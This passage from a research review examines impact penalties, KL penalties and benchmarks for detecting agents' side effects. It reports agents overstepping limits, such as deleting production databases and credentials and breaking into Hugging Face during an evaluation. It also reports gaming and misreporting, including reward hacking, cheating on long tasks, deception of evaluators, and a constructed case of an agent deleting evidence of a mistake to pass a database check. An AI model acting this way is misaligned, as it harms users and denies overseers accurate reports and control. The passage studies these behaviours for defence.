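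When GPT-3.5-turbo compared pairs of conversations, it chose the original Mixtral teacher over the agent with a 10-nat budget 85% of the time, and over the agent with a 20-nat budget 89% of the time. Lengthening the conversation without changing the budget reduced the average divergence per token, but the share of silent turns stayed the same at 10 nats and rose at 20. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to monitor the total divergence instead of the average per token.

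A divergence limit of 10 nats lets an agent always do something that the trusted policy does in only one of about 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher keeps answering a student with silence in even one of 22,000 real conversations. If they are right, the agent stayed within 10 nats of the imitator but was more than 10 nats from the people the imitator copies.

The experiment shows that an agent can steer an imitator towards a simple behaviour that people rarely show, within a budget that looks strict. It doesn't test every step of the theory, which says that policies close to the maximum reward tend to be simple. Silence is simple for reasons unrelated to the reward, and a silent teacher is merely unhelpful.

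Their fix is a more pessimistic imitator, which considers every still-plausible model of the person and assigns each action the lowest probability found in any of them. If three plausible models assign probabilities of 0.01, one in a million and 0 to the disaster, the imitator assigns it 0, and any policy that might cause it has infinite divergence from the imitator. If the true model of the person is among the plausible ones, a policy's divergence from the imitator is at least as large as its divergence from the person.

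The lowest probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the agent asks a person for help. It asks less often over time. But nobody yet knows how to build a practical version for language models, and Cohen and colleagues note that staying this close to human behaviour could also limit what the agent achieves.

### KL penalties in reasoning models

Developers often train reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, on tasks whose answers a program can check. GRPO, a common method for this training, originally included a KL penalty. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that more recent work, such as that on GLM-4.5 and the Olmo models, sometimes omits it.

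Omitting the divergence penalty makes some sense when a checker marks each answer right or wrong. Such a reward is bounded, so it can't have a heavy tail, and a model may have to move far from its starting policy to learn to reason well. But the model can still get the full reward by fooling the checker, which is a practical concern because agents have targeted their graders.

Including the penalty doesn't reliably solve the problem either. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* trained Llama-3.1-8B on tasks where no program can check the answers, using a language model that didn't reason as the judge. With penalty weights of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1, a stronger judge found similar reward hacking at every weight.

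*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes a case in which the penalty did harm. A checker accepts correct answers and some wrong ones that exploit it. Training can make the exploits more or less common among the accepted answers, depending on the conditions. In one setting where training made them less common, raising the penalty weight β to 0.3 removed this benefit and reduced accuracy from 0.978 to 0.821. The penalty had pulled the model back towards its original mixture of correct answers and exploits, which helps only if that mixture is better than the one training would have reached.

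## Software agents: changes that a check of the final state misses

Many language-model agents can now edit files, send messages and change databases. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites an agent on the coding platform Replit that destroyed more than 1,200 records in 2025. In 2026 an agent in the code editor Cursor erased the production database of the company PocketOS and the backup stored beside it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) covers 207 incidents and exploits in file systems. Agents overwrote files in 44% of them, deleted files in 39% and leaked secrets in 17%.

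Developers test software agents for side effects by taking a reading, comparing it with a baseline and reducing the difference to a score. An impact penalty has the same parts, so these tests can fail in the same ways.

### Comparing the final database

In *τ-bench* (2024), an agent serves a simulated customer of an online shop or an airline, using tools that read and change a database. The score for a task is

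r = r_action × r_output

Both factors are 0 or 1. The first is 1 if the final database is identical to the one correct outcome, and the second is 1 if the agent's replies contain all the necessary information. According to *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025), the database check compares hashes, short codes computed from the contents of the tables that can change.

For each task, the benchmark's designers wrote down the correct changes, and the baseline is the database after those changes, rather than the starting state or the result of inaction. This baseline therefore gives the agent no reason to undo the result the customer wanted. But someone has to specify the outcome of every task, and *MUA-RL* (2025) counts 115 tasks for the shop and 50 for the airline. An impact penalty was supposed to make such specifications unnecessary.

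The deviation measure is very coarse. One wrong entry and a thousand deleted orders both score 0, so after an agent's first uncorrected mistake, further damage can't lower its score. The unreachability penalty has the same problem, because once one vase is broken, breaking another doesn't increase the penalty.

Later benchmarks keep much of this design. τ²-bench adds a telecoms setting in which the customer can also use tools, so the agent may not have caused a wrong final state. *When Interfaces Speak* (2026) describes UI-TAU Bench, in which the agent builds a form for the user to fill in, but the final database must still match exactly.

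*A Matter of TASTE* (2026) acknowledges that checking only the final state overlooks what an agent does along the way. There is still a good reason to check this way, since an agent can often reach the same result by several acceptable routes. τ-bench can also check the agent's actions, but most of its tasks leave those checks out of the main reward.

### A constructed example: the deleted email

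Suppose a customer asks a shop's agent to change a delivery address. The agent first mistakenly emails a different customer to say that her order has been cancelled. The shop's database saves a copy of the email and marks her order "customer notified". The agent then notices the mistake and has three options. Whichever it chooses, it goes on to change the address correctly.

| What the agent does about the mistake | Entries that differ from the expected database | What the recipient believes |
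|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | Her order is cancelled |
| Sends a correction | 3 | Her order is fine |
| Deletes the saved email and restores the mark | 0 | Her order is cancelled |

Only the third option passes a check of the final database, but the check misses that the recipient has read the email and may already have bought the goods elsewhere. The correction helps her most but leaves the database furthest from the expected state.

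If the agent chooses the third option because of the check, it meets the test for gaming. The measured change relative to doing nothing falls from 2 to 0, while the real impact stays the same. As in offsetting, the agent returns the measured state to the baseline, but here it restores only the record. The harm is in something the measure omits, like sulphur that falls in another state. Deleting the copy also resembles the GenProg program's deletion of its target file, but this agent removes evidence of what it did and doesn't change the baseline.

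A stepwise penalty on the same entries would remove the reward for deletion. The agent would receive a penalty of 2 for sending the email and another 2 for removing the entries, for a total of 4. But the correction would bring the total to 3, while doing nothing after the email would leave it at 2, so the agent would still score better by doing nothing than by telling the recipient the truth.

### Checking what happened along the way

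*When Interfaces Speak* lists two benchmarks that check more than task completion. ToolSandbox checks milestones during the task and can fail an agent for a forbidden event. This would catch the wrong email even after the agent deletes the copy, but only if someone had thought to forbid it. AppWorld has 750 tasks in nine simulated apps and tests for unintended changes as well as completion. Those tests examine the state, so they would miss the email unless the simulation also kept the recipient's copy.

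Programmers usually judge code with a test suite, a set of small programs that check whether the software works. Qu and colleagues point out that an agent can pass every test after destroying the credentials a company needs to run its service. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) also reports 18 incidents, 3.3% of its collection, in which agents silently broke or replaced a working feature while doing an unrelated task. A test suite catches this only if it covers the original feature.

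Comparing files before and after a run catches more than checking only the final state. Qu and colleagues built 500 scenarios in which an agent can carry out a harmless request within its authority but may exceed it. Some requests state the limits of that authority more clearly than others. In one scenario, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder containing two junk files, two project files and an old file that holds the only copy of some production credentials. Three of the four agents tested deleted the credentials.

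Their system takes a snapshot of the files before and after each run. It also logs the agent's shell commands and internal tool calls, because some overreach, such as reading a password file, leaves the files unchanged. As *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* observes, nobody can make a leaked credential unread. The snapshot also has to cover more than the agent's project, since 42% of the reports in that collection involved harm outside it.

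The table gives the share of runs in which agents went beyond their authority, for three language models in four agent programs.

| Agent program | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax-M2.7 | GLM-4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.8% |
| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 6.6% | 13.5% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 10.0% | 13.1% |
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 0.2% | 4.5% |

Across the study's 15 combinations and about 7,500 runs, the average was 10.8%. The program around the model made the largest difference. OpenHands stops to ask before it continues, while the other three are more permissive. OpenHands completed 75% of tasks and Claude Code 70%, so the caution apparently did not make OpenHands less useful.

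The wording of the request can distort the result. In a smaller set of 76 hand-picked scenarios, Qu and colleagues stated in the prompt what the agent was allowed to do, and the rate for GLM-4.6 in Claude Code fell from 17.1% to 0. The effect was much smaller, 2.6 points, in the larger and more varied set. Users rarely state these permissions, so a benchmark with prompts that do may make agents look safer than they are in use.

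Fixed rules decided whether a run counted as a violation. When a person rechecked 50 runs, the rules had missed no violations, but 24% of the runs they flagged were false alarms. All the false alarms came from one kind of scenario, where an empty snapshot after the run made a rule trivially true. This is the reverse of GenProg's error, where an empty output counted as a pass, and it is safer. The rules still cover only boundaries that somebody listed in advance and actions that the logs record.

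A language model used as a judge can flag harm that nobody listed. *AgentAuditor* (2025) evaluates records of agents' behaviour, including 210 cases in which the agent acted without verification or consent and 165 in which it changed a system without a safety check. In one example, an agent reformats a hard drive without first looking for critical files. If the drive was empty, a comparison of files would show no loss, but a judge model can still flag the risk. Qu and colleagues preferred fixed rules because other researchers can reproduce the rules' verdicts exactly.

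Even a complete record of a run can miss delayed effects if it ends too soon. *ClawsBench* (2026) reports 7,224 runs in simulated mail, calendar and document services. When asked for a one-time clean-up of a mailbox, Claude Opus 4.6 created more than 23 permanent filters. The mailbox may look right when the run ends, but the filters keep acting on new mail. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, put the rate of unsafe actions in this benchmark at 7% to 33% of runs.

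### Training agents on the effects of their tools

Kovalenko and Redchych require every tool to declare what it does, so they don't have to write separate side-effect checks for each task. Their simulated office has 18 tools for email, appointments, contacts and tasks. A tool can compute something, read data, make a correctable change or make an irreversible one. They classify sending an email as irreversible because the recipients have read it. A comparison of databases can't detect this, since it shows only that the mailbox has gained a message.

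A program then replays the agent's recorded calls in a fresh copy of the office. Besides reaching the goal and giving the required answer, the agent must meet four conditions:

- Nothing outside the goal has changed.
- The user confirmed every irreversible action beforehand.
- The agent did not repeat an action that has a further effect each time, such as a payment.
- The agent read the current data before changing it.

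The rule about repetition addresses a common fault. Kovalenko and Redchych cite Jiapeng Li's *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026), which found that frontier agents repeated an action in 56% to 74% of cases where they didn't yet know whether the first attempt had worked or the request had arrived twice. A label that lets the server recognise a repeated request cut the rate from 28% to 4%.

The main model they trained was Qwen3-4B, a small open model with about 4 billion parameters. They used ordinary supervised training, with no penalty for side effects, to make it imitate about 6,000 correct runs from the simulated office and 15,000 public examples of tool use.

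Before training, the model solved 53% of 498 office tasks, changed unrelated items in 10% of them and took 94 irreversible actions without asking. After training, it solved 99%, and the first trained version broke none of the rules. On harder office tasks, which included unfamiliar kinds of requests, the success rate rose from 52% to 81%.

Kovalenko and Redchych then tested the model in an online shop whose tools it had never seen. The last column counts purchases, cancellations and refunds that the agent made without asking.

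| Version of the model | Office tasks solved | Shop tasks solved | Unconfirmed actions in 547 shop tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 53% | 74% | 7 |
| Trained | 99% | 83% | 24 |
| Trained with effects stated in the tool descriptions | 99% | 84% | 19 |
| Trained with more examples of declining unsuitable requests | 99% | 74% | 64 |
| Trained further on pairs of good and bad actions | 99% | 67% | 5 |

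Training made the model better at the shop tasks but less careful with other people's money. It had apparently learnt to ask before using particular office tools rather than before irreversible actions in general. Stating the effects in the tool descriptions helped a little, though the drop from 24 to 19 was not statistically significant. The version trained on good and bad pairs asked most reliably but solved far fewer tasks.

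A model can have a low count of violations because it does very little. Among the other small models, one version of Falcon3-3B broke no rules in the shop, but it made only 0.01 calls per task and solved 17% of the tasks. It was safe in the same way as an AUP agent whose penalty weight is so high that it never reaches its goal.

The study tested only short tasks, needing about two calls each, and models of at most 4 billion parameters, and most training used a single random seed. The simulated user also approves every proposal it recognises, even one to act on the wrong item, and the checking program counts this as confirmation. Kovalenko and Redchych suggest using that program as the reward in reinforcement learning. An agent trained this way might learn to phrase proposals so that the simulated user approves them, without learning when a real person would object.

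### Agents that target the scorer

Most of the side effects in these benchmarks look like carelessness. Gaming requires an agent whose choices respond to the check itself, and there is evidence that capable agents respond to their scorers this way. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, found cheating in at least 16% of successful runs on tasks of eight hours or more, according to URIBurner's summary of METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*.

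In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the agents' main motive seems to have been to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked. URIBurner's summary reports deceptive behaviour in about 25 of the 44 incidents METR analysed, so a side-effect check shouldn't rely on the agent's own account.

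These findings concern task-completion scores and don't measure how often agents evade checks for side effects. But if developers add such a check to the score, there is little reason to expect agents to treat it differently from the rest of the score.

### Impact penalties in current systems

There appears to be no published case of a frontier model being trained with an explicit impact penalty, so there are no published examples of such a model gaming one. Developers don't publish every detail of their training, so some may use these penalties privately. The KL penalty is common, but it penalizes changes in the model's behaviour rather than changes in the world.

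The nearest published example is a reward used to train GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that the company's coding models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they encountered a user's edits. OpenAI therefore trained the model alongside a simulated user who made conflicting edits, and rewarded it for not reverting them. Undoing a user's edits resembles interference, though no impact penalty caused the behavior.

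The reward protects one thing that OpenAI knew was at risk. As described, it would be the same whether or not the agent also deleted an unrelated folder. OpenAI separately built an evaluation for destructive actions in general.

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, tested an AUP-style penalty that applies when a language-model agent chooses between actions, not during training.

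*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) proposes including AUP in the agent's objective. The agent has five goals, in order of priority: deferring to people, keeping the off-switch usable, telling the truth, having little impact, and doing its task. The goals are weighted so that task reward can't make up for a failure on a higher goal. Krakovna and colleagues chose a penalty so that a large enough reward could justify some side effects, and Nayebi's ranking removes that flexibility.

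The impact goal uses the agent's beliefs, because an agent usually can't observe the whole state of the world. If b is its belief before an action, b′ its belief afterwards and uₖ one of K auxiliary utilities, the measured change is

d = (1/K) · Σₖ |E_b[uₖ] − E_b′[uₖ]|

Suppose measured change is the average change in two expected utilities, where one utility is 1 if the off-switch works and the other is 1 if a backup exists. If an action leaves the probability that the off-switch works at 0.98 but lowers the probability that a backup exists from 0.9 to 0.1, the measured change is (0 + 0.8)/2 = 0.4.

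Nayebi defines inaction as leaving the world exactly as it is, so the baseline is the agent's belief before the action. This baseline could penalize the agent for changes that other people make, as the starting-state baseline did on the sushi belt.

The proposal requires every program the agent launches to inherit the same five goals. This rules out Armstrong's subagent by assumption, but it is hard to see how a rolling boulder or a permanent mail filter could inherit those goals.

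Nayebi proves that the probability of a safety failure stays small if the learnt versions of the goals are accurate enough. The abstract describes this accuracy as a mean-squared error, but the theorems require a limit on the largest error over all possible histories. A developer can estimate the average error from test data, but a low average does not rule out a rare history with a large error, which an optimiser may find. Nayebi accepts that the risk of reward hacking then depends on the quality of the evaluation. The paper gives proofs and suggests how to build each goal into a language model, but it reports no experiment in which an agent trains on these goals.
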